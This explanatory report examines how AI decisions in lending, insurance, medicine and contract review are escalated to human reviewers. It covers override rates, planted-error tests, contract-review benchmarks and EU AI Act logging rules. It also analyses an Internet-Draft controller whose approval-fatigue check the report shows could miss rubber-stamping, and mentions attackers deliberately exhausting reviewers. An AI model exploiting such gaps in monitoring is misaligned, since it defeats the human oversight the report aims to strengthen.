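Officials at the same institutions doubt that human approval can be relied on so heavily. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider it more important to retain overall accountability. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in June that relying on a human for every action an AI agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic" (*Agents of change*, Breeden, 2026).

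The Bank of England (2026) summarized roundtables with financial firms, where several participants also wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one member of this group of industry and academic experts warned that errors may become difficult to detect as the use of AI grows. The member suggested that it may become necessary to monitor a system's individual components in real time, rather than its outputs.

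Breeden's argument is mainly about the number of actions, while the heart-sound experiment is about whether people can see an error at all. Risk-based triggers help with the number of actions, because a bank that escalates 50 payments a day instead of 5,000 gives its reviewers time to read them. Fewer escalations don't help a reviewer who lacks the information to tell a fraudulent invoice from a real one, so the bank would also have to provide the supplier's payment history or a way to call the supplier.

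### When reviewers do improve decisions

Reviewers can correct many of an AI's errors even when they miss many others. When the AI was wrong every time, the heart-sound participants still got 58% right. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for success: people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. In the last three blocks, the participants met only the first standard.

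Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared human and AI performance across 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The first block of the heart-sound experiment follows that pattern, because people using a 90% accurate system did worse than the system alone. The second and third blocks do not, because people were more accurate than the AI but its advice made them less accurate. The outdated 96% figure may explain this, since reviewers need a realistic idea of the system's current accuracy to tell when to trust their own judgment.

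Reviewers also need information or skills that the system lacks. MASAI's radiologists read the images themselves and overruled most of the software's highest-risk flags, which avoided many false alarms. The underwriter who saw only the system's $310 figure had no independent information to check it against.

Feedback may help as well. Penda's clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved after coaching and comparisons with their peers, although the alerts had also become more reliable.

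Reviewers who judge independently of an AI can still make errors, even when the AI is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI correctly identified every severe case of a narrowed heart valve. Cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. With the AI's help, they worked faster and agreed with each other more, but their reporting patterns stayed similar, especially among the most experienced. They resisted automation bias, but they also missed the benefit of the AI's accuracy.

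### Time, overrides and planted errors

An insurer that wants to know whether its reviewers really review has several measures, and all of them can mislead.

Time spent on each file is the easiest measure to collect. Very short times can prove that nobody read the file, as they did at Cigna, but a reviewer can leave a file open while answering email, so long times prove little. If the insurer sets a two-minute minimum, reviewers may simply keep each file open for two minutes. An average can also hide unread files. A reviewer who spends one second on each of 50 files and ten minutes on another averages almost 13 seconds per file. The share of files that the reviewer never opened would be more informative.

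The override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers change, is harder to interpret. The FSB's draft recommends investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, as well as patterns of overrides that suggest a deeper problem with the system. A rate near zero could mean that reviewers approve everything unread or that the system is excellent. Even a rate that looks healthy can be deceptive, as in this invented example of two reviewers who each receive 1,000 proposed denials:

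| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials proposed | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong denials corrected | 45 | 10 |
| Correct denials overturned | 5 | 40 |
| Errors after review | 10 | 80 |

Reviewers A and B each override 5% of the proposals. Reviewer A removes most of the errors, while Reviewer B leaves more errors than there would have been without review.

A change in how often people disagree with the system can be more useful than the rate itself. In the heart-sound experiment, the first answers of the physician who is right 80% of the time alone would differ from the AI's about 3 times in the first ten recordings, 4 in the second ten, 5 in the third and 8 in the last. One person could easily overlook the early change. A hospital that pooled the first answers of 24 such physicians would see disagreement rise from about 26% in the first ten recordings to 44%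 in the second ten, far more than chance would explain. Although answering first did not improve the participants' decisions, it produces data that could reveal a failing system. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual physicians to detect malfunctions at scale.

The hospital has to store first answers to use them this way. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Overall accuracy can hide both kinds of change. In one experiment the review describes, 20 operators scanned the same five patients, and their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% after. The AI may have changed almost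 nothing, or it may have caused about as many errors as it corrected.

Unlike first answers, planted errors show whether a reviewer was right, because the insurer already knows the correct decision. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes mixing known errors into reviewers' work, measuring how many they catch and using the result to set thresholds at which the machine must defer. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted wrong denials, the catch rate is 75%, but with so few cases, the 95% interval runs from 51% to 91%. The insurer must also plant correct denials, or a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score, and it must remove the test cases before they affect a patient.

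The choice of planted errors matters even more. A claim for a pregnancy test on a man is easy to construct and easy to catch. It is harder to construct a case in which one sentence in a hospital letter justifies an unusual scan, and harder for a reviewer to notice that sentence. A reviewer could catch every planted error of the obvious kind and still miss most real errors of the subtler kind. Reviewers may also learn to recognize the tests.

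Frequent errors can keep people more alert than they would be in ordinary work. Half of the recommendations in the heart-sound experiment were wrong, as were about a quarter of those in the mammogram experiment. If an insurer's system gets one denial in 200 wrong, a reviewer may go days without seeing a mistake. To find out how many real errors get through, the insurer could give a random sample of signed denials to a second clinician, who would see the full patient file but not the system's proposal or the first reviewer's decision.

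## Contract review: which clauses go to a lawyer

A contract may have 40 clauses that affect one another, whereas a health insurer's reviewer checks one decision in each file. A lawyer who uses an AI system to review the contract may read only the three or four clauses that the system escalates. The lawyer then depends on the system's judgment of the rest, including any that look harmless separately but not when read together.

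### From the playbook to a proposed edit

A contract review system compares each clause with a playbook, which lists the terms a company or law firm prefers, accepts and refuses. *Playbook-Driven AI Redlining Benchmarks 2026*, a guide from the software vendor Sirion, suggests that the playbook's entry on liability could give a maximum amount, the permitted exceptions, and whether the limit protects both sides or only one.

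The system splits the contract into clauses, matches them to playbook entries and judges whether they comply. If a clause doesn't comply, the system proposes an edit, escalates the clause to a lawyer or does both. A proposed edit can introduce new problems, so someone should approve it before it goes to the other side. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) scored almost 9,000 clauses written by four models and placed 36% in the middle of its five-level risk scale, the level for ambiguous drafting.

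The simplest way to build such a system is to give a language model the playbook and the contract and ask what doesn't comply. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) tested this with 95 guidelines from a company's playbook and five non-disclosure agreements. The company's legal team verified the right answer for all 475 combinations. With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1 was right 75.8% of the time and raised many false alarms. Most of the terms were acceptable, so a program that approved everything would have scored 86.5%.

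PolicyGuard turns each guideline into a rule, for example that an agreement is non-compliant if it protects spoken information but allows more than ten days to confirm that information in writing. It uses the same model only to answer factual questions, such as how long the deadline is, and to cite the text that supports each answer. Ordinary software then applies the rule. This raised accuracy to 93.4%, and 97% of the decisions were identical across ten repeated runs. A lawyer who disagrees with a finding can also see whether the model misread the contract or the rule is wrong.

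### What sends a clause to a lawyer

The most obvious reason to send a clause to a lawyer is that its terms are unacceptable. *RCBSF* (2026), on automated contract revision, gives the example of a provider that must cover all of a client's losses "regardless of cause". A system can recognize this problem from the clause alone.

A missing clause leaves no text to flag, so the system has to check the contract for each term the playbook requires. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites a casino construction contract that lacked a waiver of consequential damages, meaning indirect losses such as lost profits. The omission led to a $14.5 million liability, more than 20 times the contract's fee. The system should also look for terms in the contract that aren't in the company's template, as *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes.

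Conflicting clauses are harder to find because the system must first work out which clauses to compare. A contract with 40 clauses has 780 possible pairs. *CLASH* (2026), which looks for contradictions across policy documents, searches for likely pairs and then checks each pair with its surrounding text.

Unfamiliar governing law should trigger an escalation even if every clause looks normal. *RCBSF* describes a test in which its system reviewed a contract under German law and proposed a clause confirming that the parties had exchanged "consideration", something of value. English and US law generally require consideration for a binding contract, but German law doesn't. That edit was merely unnecessary, but the same gap could lead a system to approve a clause that a German court wouldn't enforce. Checking the governing law against a fixed list of familiar legal systems is a better trigger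 than the model's confidence, because a model can still be highly confident when it lacks the local rule.

The last two triggers, high contract value and low confidence, are related. Under the threshold formula from the loan experiment, if a lawyer's review of a clause costs $100 and a mistake would cost $2,000, the system can act alone at 95% confidence. If the mistake would cost $200,000, it needs 99.95%. No published test shows that a model's confidence is reliable at that level, so it makes more sense to send every contract above a set value to a lawyer.

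### A liability cap that an indemnity removes

In a hypothetical example, a company repairs refrigeration equipment for a supermarket chain for $200,000 a year. The chain sends its standard supplier agreement, and the repair company's AI system reviews it. The system escalates any judgment below 85% confidence and any contract worth more than $1 million. This contract runs for three years, so it is worth $600,000.

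| Clause | Playbook | What the system finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Within 60 days | 45 days | Accepted |
| Termination | At least 60 days' notice | The customer can leave without notice | Escalated, with a proposed edit |
| Indirect losses | Neither side pays for them | No such clause | Escalated as missing |
| Governing law | One of five US states | One of the five | Accepted |
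| 9.1, liability cap | At most 150% of annual fees | 100% of annual fees | Accepted at 97% confidence |
| 14.1, indemnity | Only for losses from the supplier's own breach | Only for losses from the supplier's own breach | Accepted at 95% confidence |
| 22.4, general terms | No entry | Not compared | None |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If the repair company breaches the agreement, clause 14.1 makes it cover all of the chain's losses. The person who wrote the playbook accepted such indemnities, assuming the cap would limit them. But clause 22.4 reads, "Nothing in this agreement limits the supplier's liability under clause 14."

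Suppose a careless repair causes a freezer to fail and $1.5 million of food spoils. Under the cap alone, the repair company would owe at most $200,000. The chain instead claims the full $1.5 million under the indemnity. The cap therefore no longer protects the company against the claims it is most likely to face.

Lawyers deliberately use indemnities to create exceptions to waivers of indirect damages. *ACORD* (2025), a collection of clause searches for contract drafting, includes searches for such exceptions.

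Both confidence figures in the example can be perfectly calibrated. The system correctly found that the cap complies with the playbook's entry on caps and the indemnity with the entry on indemnities, but it was not asked whether the cap limits the indemnity. A threshold high enough to escalate these two clauses would also escalate nearly everything else. The trigger for conflicting clauses might not fire either, because clause 22.4 resolves the conflict by making the indemnity prevail.

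The lawyer receives the two escalated items and a summary that marks the cap as acceptable. The system is meant to save the lawyer from reading the rest of the agreement, though a careful lawyer might read it anyway.

The company could fix this with a rule to escalate any contract in which an indemnity falls outside the cap. To apply that rule, the system would have to search the whole contract for mentions of clause 9, clause 14 or limits on liability. Comparing the contract with the company's template would also show that clause 22.4 had been added.

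A useful escalation record would cite all three clauses, quote their text and give the reason: "The cap in 9.1 does not apply to losses under 14.1, because of 22.4." It would also identify the playbook entry and its version. A record that reads "liability cap, acceptable, 97%" would be useless to someone investigating the $1.5 million claim. If the system accepts a cap, the record should list the other clauses it checked. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the system checked clause 22.4 and got it wrong or never checked it.

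Even without such interactions, a system can be highly confident about each clause and still be likely to make an error somewhere in the contract. If it is right about each of 40 clauses 97% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all 40 right in only about 30% of contracts.

### How the tools compare with lawyers

Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025, compared lawyers with four legal AI products on the same tasks. The lawyers had two weeks and didn't know they were taking part in a study. In redlining (marking up proposed changes to a contract), the lawyers scored 79.7%, while the two products entered for that task scored 65.0% and 53.6%.

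The products did better at extracting information from documents. Two scored slightly above the lawyers' 71.1%, though within the margin of error. But when asked for all the text on warranty disclaimers in a document with three such clauses, every product found only one or two. A lawyer who sees a correct clause in the answer has little reason to suspect that others are missing.

A drafting study reported in LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) was more favorable to AI. Human lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time. The best AI tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 73.3% of the time and the best lawyer 70%, a difference of one task out of 30.

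Both studies are old for this technology, and newer comparisons often come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. For example, LegalOn, which sells contract review software, reports in *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) that general-purpose models fail at worrying rates without legal-specific training.

Researchers still rely heavily on two datasets from 2021: CUAD, in which law students marked 41 types of clause in commercial contracts, and ContractNLI, in which statements are labelled as supported, contradicted or not mentioned by a non-disclosure agreement. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the ContractNLI questions, and they scored between 74% and 83%. GPT-6 Astra scored 82%, about a point below the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. No lawyers took the test, so the study doesn't show whether a lawyer would score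 higher or lower.

### Missed clauses and confident mistakes

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on finding clauses in the CUAD contracts, with "no related clause" as an allowed answer. It reports how often the models wrongly gave that answer, and its combined accuracy scores imply the values in the other two columns here.

| Model | Returned the whole clause when there was one | Answered "no related clause" when there was one | Returned text when there was no clause |
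|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 7% | About 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 1% | About 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 2.5% | About 32% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 25% | About 6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly reported only 1% of existing clauses as missing, but it also often returned text when there was no clause to find. A trigger for missing clauses fires only if the model reports that there is no clause, so with Gemini it would have failed in about half of the cases where the clause was absent. With Qwen3 8B, the trigger would have worked much better in those cases, but it would also have flagged a quarter of the existing clauses as missing.

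Some models flag almost everything. Roy Choudhury and colleagues planted defects in contracts and asked models whether each contract contained any. On the commercial contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught over 90% of the altered ones, but its accuracy was about 48% because it also flagged nearly all the unaltered ones. It would give a lawyer almost no help in deciding which contracts to read.

A common way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times. Zhang and colleagues asked one question about each of 93 contracts 12 times, in four formats. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer every time for 76 of the contracts, and 6 of those answers were wrong. If a company escalated only the questions on which the answers varied, lawyers would get 17 questions and never see the 6 wrong answers. Jev, a cheaper model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing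 text, was more consistent but less accurate. Under the same rule, lawyers would get 9 questions and never see 17 wrong answers. A majority vote among three answers made almost no difference to accuracy.

A second model is not a fully independent check, because it can make the same mistakes as the first. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), six models tried to identify a hidden clause in each of 119 recent contracts. They were right 87% of the time overall and 93.6% when the clause matched the usual default, but all six failed on the same five contracts. In a related test that reversed the contracts' orientation, accuracy was about 60%. The models seem to rely on what contracts normally contain, which is a serious weakness when the reviewer's job is to notice unusual clauses.

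The most informative test of whether legal models abstain when they should uses case law. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings (legal rulings) the court was citing. Demir removed the right holding from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, so the correct answer to those was "none of these". Six ordinary language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Jev did so in 30%, but it also chose no holding in 26% of the questions that included the right one.

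Gemini 3.8 Flash alone cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a second model agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4%, but unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary review, and in most legal work it is far worse.

But no lawyer reviewed anything in that experiment, and its questions were not about contracts. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) studies when a contract tool should return no answer, which is different from sending a clause to a lawyer. No published study appears to have measured escalation in contract review: how many clauses a system wrongly kept, how many it passed on unnecessarily, and whether the lawyers who received them made the right decision. To measure this, a legal department would need lawyers to read whole contracts,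 including the clauses the system kept, without seeing its results first.

### What a lawyer has to check

In July 2024, the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512 on lawyers' use of generative AI. The opinion is guidance, and each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, a competent lawyer must reasonably understand what a tool can and can't do, and must verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers who manage others must set clear policies on AI and make sure that staff are trained and follow the rules.

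Under the opinion, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all. The lawyer can instead test the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and checking the summaries against them. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer may rely on the tool for the rest.

This rule is sensible, but its value depends on the test set. A lawyer who tests a tool on 50 standard agreements will mostly measure how it handles standard clauses, where models do best. The lawyer would learn little about how it handles agreements under another country's law, or contracts in which clause 22.4 cancels clause 9.1. Summaries are also easier to check than escalations, because the lawyer can compare a summary with the text but has to read the entire contract to find a clause the tool should have escalated.

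Later proposals have focused on court filings. Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch for its citations and quotations. Neither proposal sets a standard for checking a contract. That gap matters because a court or an opponent may spot a false citation within weeks, while a bad indemnity clause can go unnoticed until something goes wrong and someone makes a claim under it.

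### Garfield AI and the move from full checks to sampling

England has gone further than most places in letting AI do legal work directly for clients. In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that it had authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts. It handles debts of up to £10,000 and charges from £2 for a "polite chaser" letter, according to the Law Gazette. New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025) reports that the firm works only for claimants and can also draft claim forms, settlement letters and responses to documents. The SRA said the system would not propose case law, because language models are especially likely to get it wrong.

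The client must approve each step, so the system can't send a letter or file a claim on its own. The law firm's founder, Philip Young, told Legal Futures that he was also checking every document the system produced during a staggered launch (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*). He planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results.

Client approval and lawyer review catch different errors. A café owner who approves a letter knows whether the customer owes £3,000 or has already paid half of it. The owner probably doesn't know whether the claim is too old to bring or whether the letter admits something that will hurt the case. A solicitor can spot those problems but may not know about the payment. Under sampling, the client still approves every document, but most go out without a lawyer reading them.

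Young did not say how accurate the system must be before full checking ends. For Legion Health's pilot, Utah set a minimum rate of agreement between the system and physicians. A similar minimum for agreement between Garfield's system and a solicitor would let the SRA or a client judge whether Garfield moved to sampling too soon. If Garfield samples by risk, it should also check some randomly chosen low-risk documents.

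Named solicitors answer for all of the system's output, whatever share of the documents they read, and the firm must carry insurance, according to Irish Legal News' *First AI-driven law firm approved by regulator*. This gives clients someone to complain to and the solicitors a good reason to choose their sample carefully. Small, similar debts are also much easier to start with than supplier agreements, because a client can claim at most £10,000 and the documents follow a set procedure.

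### Detailed reasons and legal privilege

A contract record is most useful if it explains why a lawyer accepted a risk. The repair company's lawyer might write, "We accept the uncapped indemnity because we need to keep this customer, although the older freezers often fail after servicing." This note would help a manager who reviews the decision a year later, but it would help the supermarket chain more if the chain obtained it in a lawsuit over the spoiled food.

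In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material that a lawyer, or someone acting for the lawyer, prepares in anticipation of litigation. Most contract review happens before any dispute, so companies usually have to rely on attorney-client privilege.

In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, considered how these rules apply to AI chats. The defendant, Bradley Heppner, who was charged with fraud, had used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defense, without his lawyers asking him to. According to Ogletree, federal agents seized his devices, which held the documents and the logs of his prompts. His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged.

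The judge disagreed. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) explained that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on the conversations and disclose them to third parties. Heppner also hadn't been seeking legal advice from Claude, and sending the documents to his lawyers later did not make them privileged. If he had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege in it. Rakoff also cited a January 2026 ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, which found that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily share with a platform that keeps them in the normal course of business.

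Saiber's *Federal Court Rules Client's AI-Generated Documents Not Privileged* (2026) argues that the court's reasoning on confidentiality would also threaten privilege in any email sent through a free Gmail account, a result courts have historically not accepted. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a federal court in Michigan reached a contrasting result in a civil case in which a person without a lawyer had used ChatGPT.

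The ruling is also narrower than some reports suggested. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects the idea that using AI automatically waives privilege. Judge Rakoff wrote that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, because it might then have acted as the lawyers' agent. The Washington Legal Foundation adds that Rakoff didn't decide what happens to privilege when lawyers use AI themselves or when the tool isn't public.

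The way a clause reaches the lawyer therefore matters. If a sales manager pastes the supermarket's agreement into a public chatbot, adds what the company's lawyer said about it and only then asks the lawyer for help, the manager is in much the same position as Heppner. A legal department has a much stronger claim to privilege if it reviews the agreement in its own system, under a contract that keeps the data confidential, though no court ruling mentioned here confirms it. Under Opinion 512, lawyers also need a client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a tool that learns from it, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough.

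Some firms run a model on their own computers to keep client material away from outside companies. Demir trained a small model on Jev's probabilities in about 90 minutes on one workstation, and it matched Jev's accuracy on the case-law test. But running a model locally doesn't make the logs privileged. In Heppner's case, the agents took the records from his own devices.

A company can reduce the conflict by keeping two linked records. The first would hold the facts: the three clauses, the playbook rule, the trigger, the lawyer's name and the decision to accept. The second would hold the lawyer's advice, with access limited to people who need it. If a court ordered the company to hand over the first record, the supermarket chain would learn that a lawyer had accepted the indemnity, but not what the lawyer thought about the freezers. Separating the records can't guarantee privilege, because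 a court looks at a document's content and purpose rather than its label. An internal auditor would need both records, since the first shows that the lawyer saw clause 22.4 but not whether accepting it was reasonable.

The system also needs to keep the playbook confidential. If it leaves a comment in the returned draft saying "100% of annual fees, acceptable up to 150%", the supermarket chain will know how much more it can ask for.

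## How an escalation is recorded so that its reasons can be checked

If every clinic, bank and legal department designed its own escalation record, an auditor would have to learn each one. Two texts try to set common requirements. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires certain systems to keep logs but specifies little about their contents. A technical draft by Tom Sato of MyAuberge, a Japanese company, lists the fields a record should contain, but nobody has to follow it.

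### Which uses the AI Act covers

The Act's main duties on logging and oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside certification under a law listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices.

| Use | High-risk? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
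| Judging a person's creditworthiness | Yes, except for fraud detection | December 2, 2027 |
| Judging a company's creditworthiness | No, the entry covers only people | – |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for life or health insurance | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Reading mammograms, or other medical device software that needs outside certification | Yes | August 2, 2028 |
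| Helping a court to research or apply the law | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Reviewing contracts for a company or law firm | No entry | – |

An Annex III system can avoid being classed as high-risk if it performs only a minor task, such as sorting documents, but not if it profiles people, as a credit-scoring system does. The entry on health insurance doesn't clearly cover the denial of claims, so a system like Cigna's might fall outside it.

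The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these dates in July. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses, but warns companies not to treat the change as a broad pause.

A high-risk system already on the market before the Act's start date will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore install a credit model in November 2027 and use it for years without having to meet the Act's logging requirement, as long as the design stayed much the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

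Medical devices may get a further exemption. The amended Act lets the European Commission limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equal protection, and the Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify the cases. Those articles include the ones on logging and human oversight, but not Article 26, which covers the duties of hospitals and other organizations that use the systems.

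### What the Act leaves out of the log

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must include events that help people identify risks or substantial changes in the system and monitor its performance after it goes on sale.

The Act lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that recognizes faces in a crowd, and not for systems that score credit or read mammograms. A biometric identification log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

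If the log for the electrician's loan application contains only the time, the score of 80 and the word "escalated", it shows that the application went to an underwriter but not why. To explain the escalation, the log also needs the cut-offs of 70 and 105.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a separate rule on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system's provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require a system to escalate any particular kind of case, except biometric matches, which two people must normally confirm. It also doesn't require reviewers to record why they agreed or disagreed.

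The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A regulator could use that rule to challenge a process that gives reviewers about a second per file, as Cigna's did. But the article doesn't require the kind of time records that revealed Cigna's pace.

The three articles therefore leave open:

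- which trigger fired, and what its threshold was that day
- which other triggers the system checked
- what the reviewer looked at before deciding, and the reason for the decision
- how much detail the log needs for cases the system handled alone

Article 86 of the Act fills a small part of the gap by giving people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in many high-risk decisions that seriously affect them. A bank could hardly provide that explanation without knowing which trigger caused the escalation, but the Act doesn't specify what the bank must store.

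A technical standard could settle which fields the record contains. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing one on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which reached the draft stage in 2025. In July 2026 the European Union cited delays to standards as one reason for amending the AI Act. A company that follows a standard formally recognized by the EU can presume that it meets the matching legal duty. Without such a standard, the company must decide for itself which events are relevant and be ready to defend its choice. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* points out that the provider must also tell its customers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, so the provider will make some of these decisions for the hospital or bank that uses the product.

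### The Human Escalation Mechanism

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) goes into far more detail. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard. Sato published the first version in May 2026. The seventh revision, dated September 5, expires on March 5, 2027.

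The draft is still unstable. One revision left out whole sections, including the rules on what happens when nobody answers, and the next restored them. The draft mentions a reference implementation and a hotel guest agent that sends messages through WhatsApp and LINE, but it includes no test results for either and mentions no independent implementation.

Its central idea is a controller, software that sits between the AI agent and anything the agent can change. The agent submits its proposed action, its confidence and its reasons. If a trigger fires, the controller freezes the case and sends a request to the first person on a list. Until someone decides, the agent can read and plan but can't act. The person can approve the action, approve it with limits, choose a different action, end the session or ask for more time. If a budget has run out, they can also authorize more money.

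The draft has ten classes of trigger. Three are a written policy that requires a human, a statement by the agent that it is unsure, and a monitored value that crosses a limit. Four more are a cancelled task, conflicting laws in different countries, signs of grave harm, and signs of illegal conduct. The last three are stages of running out of budget. For the grave harm, illegal conduct and budget triggers, the controller must not wait for the agent to express doubt. The illegal conduct trigger still depends on how strong the evidence is, and the draft does not specify how to measure that strength.

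Separately, ten "interaction classes" govern what passes between the controller and the reviewer:

| Group | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| Before an action | Asks for missing information, or asks the person to confirm |
| Decision support | Presents two to five options in neutral language, and reminds a person who hasn't answered |
| Limits and changes of plan | Reports that the agent is beyond its competence, or is about to do something other than it declared |
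| High stakes and fatigue | Requires review in certain fields, and pauses a reviewer who seems to approve without thinking |
| Emotion and consent | Warns a reviewer who seems upset, without blocking them, and asks for consent to use personal data |

The high-stakes rule covers medicine, explicitly including prescriptions, as well as aviation and nuclear power. A person must approve every action in these fields beforehand and give a written reason, and the operator can't turn the rule off. Under this rule, Doctronic could stay in phase one of Utah's pilot but could not move to phases two or three. The rule doesn't cover lending or contract review, though a bank could add them.

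Sato presents this rule as a way to satisfy Article 14(3)(d) of the AI Act, but Article 14(3) has only points (a) and (b) in the European Commission's text. The Act also doesn't require human approval of every medical decision. Sato's draft places automatic logging under Article 14 instead of Article 12. A company that copied the draft's compliance table into an audit file would repeat these mistakes.

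### When the rule fires and the model has no doubts

One of the draft's better ideas is to have the controller log a "layer discrepancy" when one of its own triggers fires but the agent has expressed no uncertainty. Suppose a refill agent reports 94% confidence and no concerns, but a rule triggers an escalation because the patient's last blood test is too old. The log then shows both that the case was escalated and that the agent gave no warning.

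Over a few thousand cases, a clinic could count how often the agent overlooked something that a rule caught. If this happened more often after a model update, the clinic would know that the new model depended more heavily on the rules. The count would still leave out every case in which the rule and the agent both failed.

### The approval-fatigue check

The draft also includes a check meant to detect reviewers who approve without reading. Before accepting an approval, the controller calculates a "readiness score" between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.40 and the controller finds a second warning sign, such as three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each, the reviewer can't approve anything for 30 minutes by default.

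Sato describes a purchasing manager whose time per approval falls from 45 seconds to under 3 seconds. Here is the score for such a manager after ten identical approvals, calculated with the draft's default weights. The session is still short, and the manager shows no sign of emotional strain.

| Part of the score | Weight | Mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with the manager's usual pace | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
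| Variety of decisions | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Written reasons, where recommended | 0.20 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 0.20 |
| Length of session | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Signs of emotional strain | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | 0.35 or 0.55 |

If the manager skipped reasons that the system recommended, the score is 0.35 and the pause begins. But the draft doesn't generally recommend reasons for plain approvals, and it doesn't define the mark for reasons when none were due. If that case gets full marks, the score is 0.55, which triggers neither the pause nor the milder warning that starts below 0.55. The check could therefore miss the behavior it was designed to catch.

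The controller also raises an alert instead of imposing the pause if over 40% of the escalations behind the low score came from one agent session within 15 minutes. This rule is meant to stop an attacker from wearing a reviewer out on purpose, but it means that a reviewer who works with a single busy agent may rarely get a pause.

The score also doesn't measure whether the approvals were right. Someone who receives 40 routine orders may have good reason to approve them all quickly. Planting errors would test this more directly, and the score could help decide when to do so.

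### One escalated request and one handled alone

Neither text gives an auditor a complete record, so the invented example below shows what one could contain. In it, a clinic's system handles two requests for levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, on the same morning.

| | Request 4417, escalated | Request 4418, handled alone |
|---|---|---|
| Received | November 3, 2026, 09:02:11 | November 3, 2026, 09:04:37 |
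| Software | Model 5.2, rules version 14 | Model 5.2, rules version 14 |
| Information seen | Label, dispensing history, patient's answers, thyroid test of August 14, 2025 | Label, dispensing history, patient's answers, thyroid test of May 20, 2026 |
| Information missing | A test from the past year; hospital letters (no access) | Hospital letters (no access) |
| Trigger 1: patient reports a danger sign | Did not fire (none reported) | Did not fire (none reported) |
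| Trigger 2: last test more than 365 days old | **Fired (446 days)** | Did not fire (167 days) |
| Trigger 3: confidence below 90% | Did not fire (94%) | Did not fire (93%) |
| Proposed action | Renew for 90 days | Renew for 90 days |
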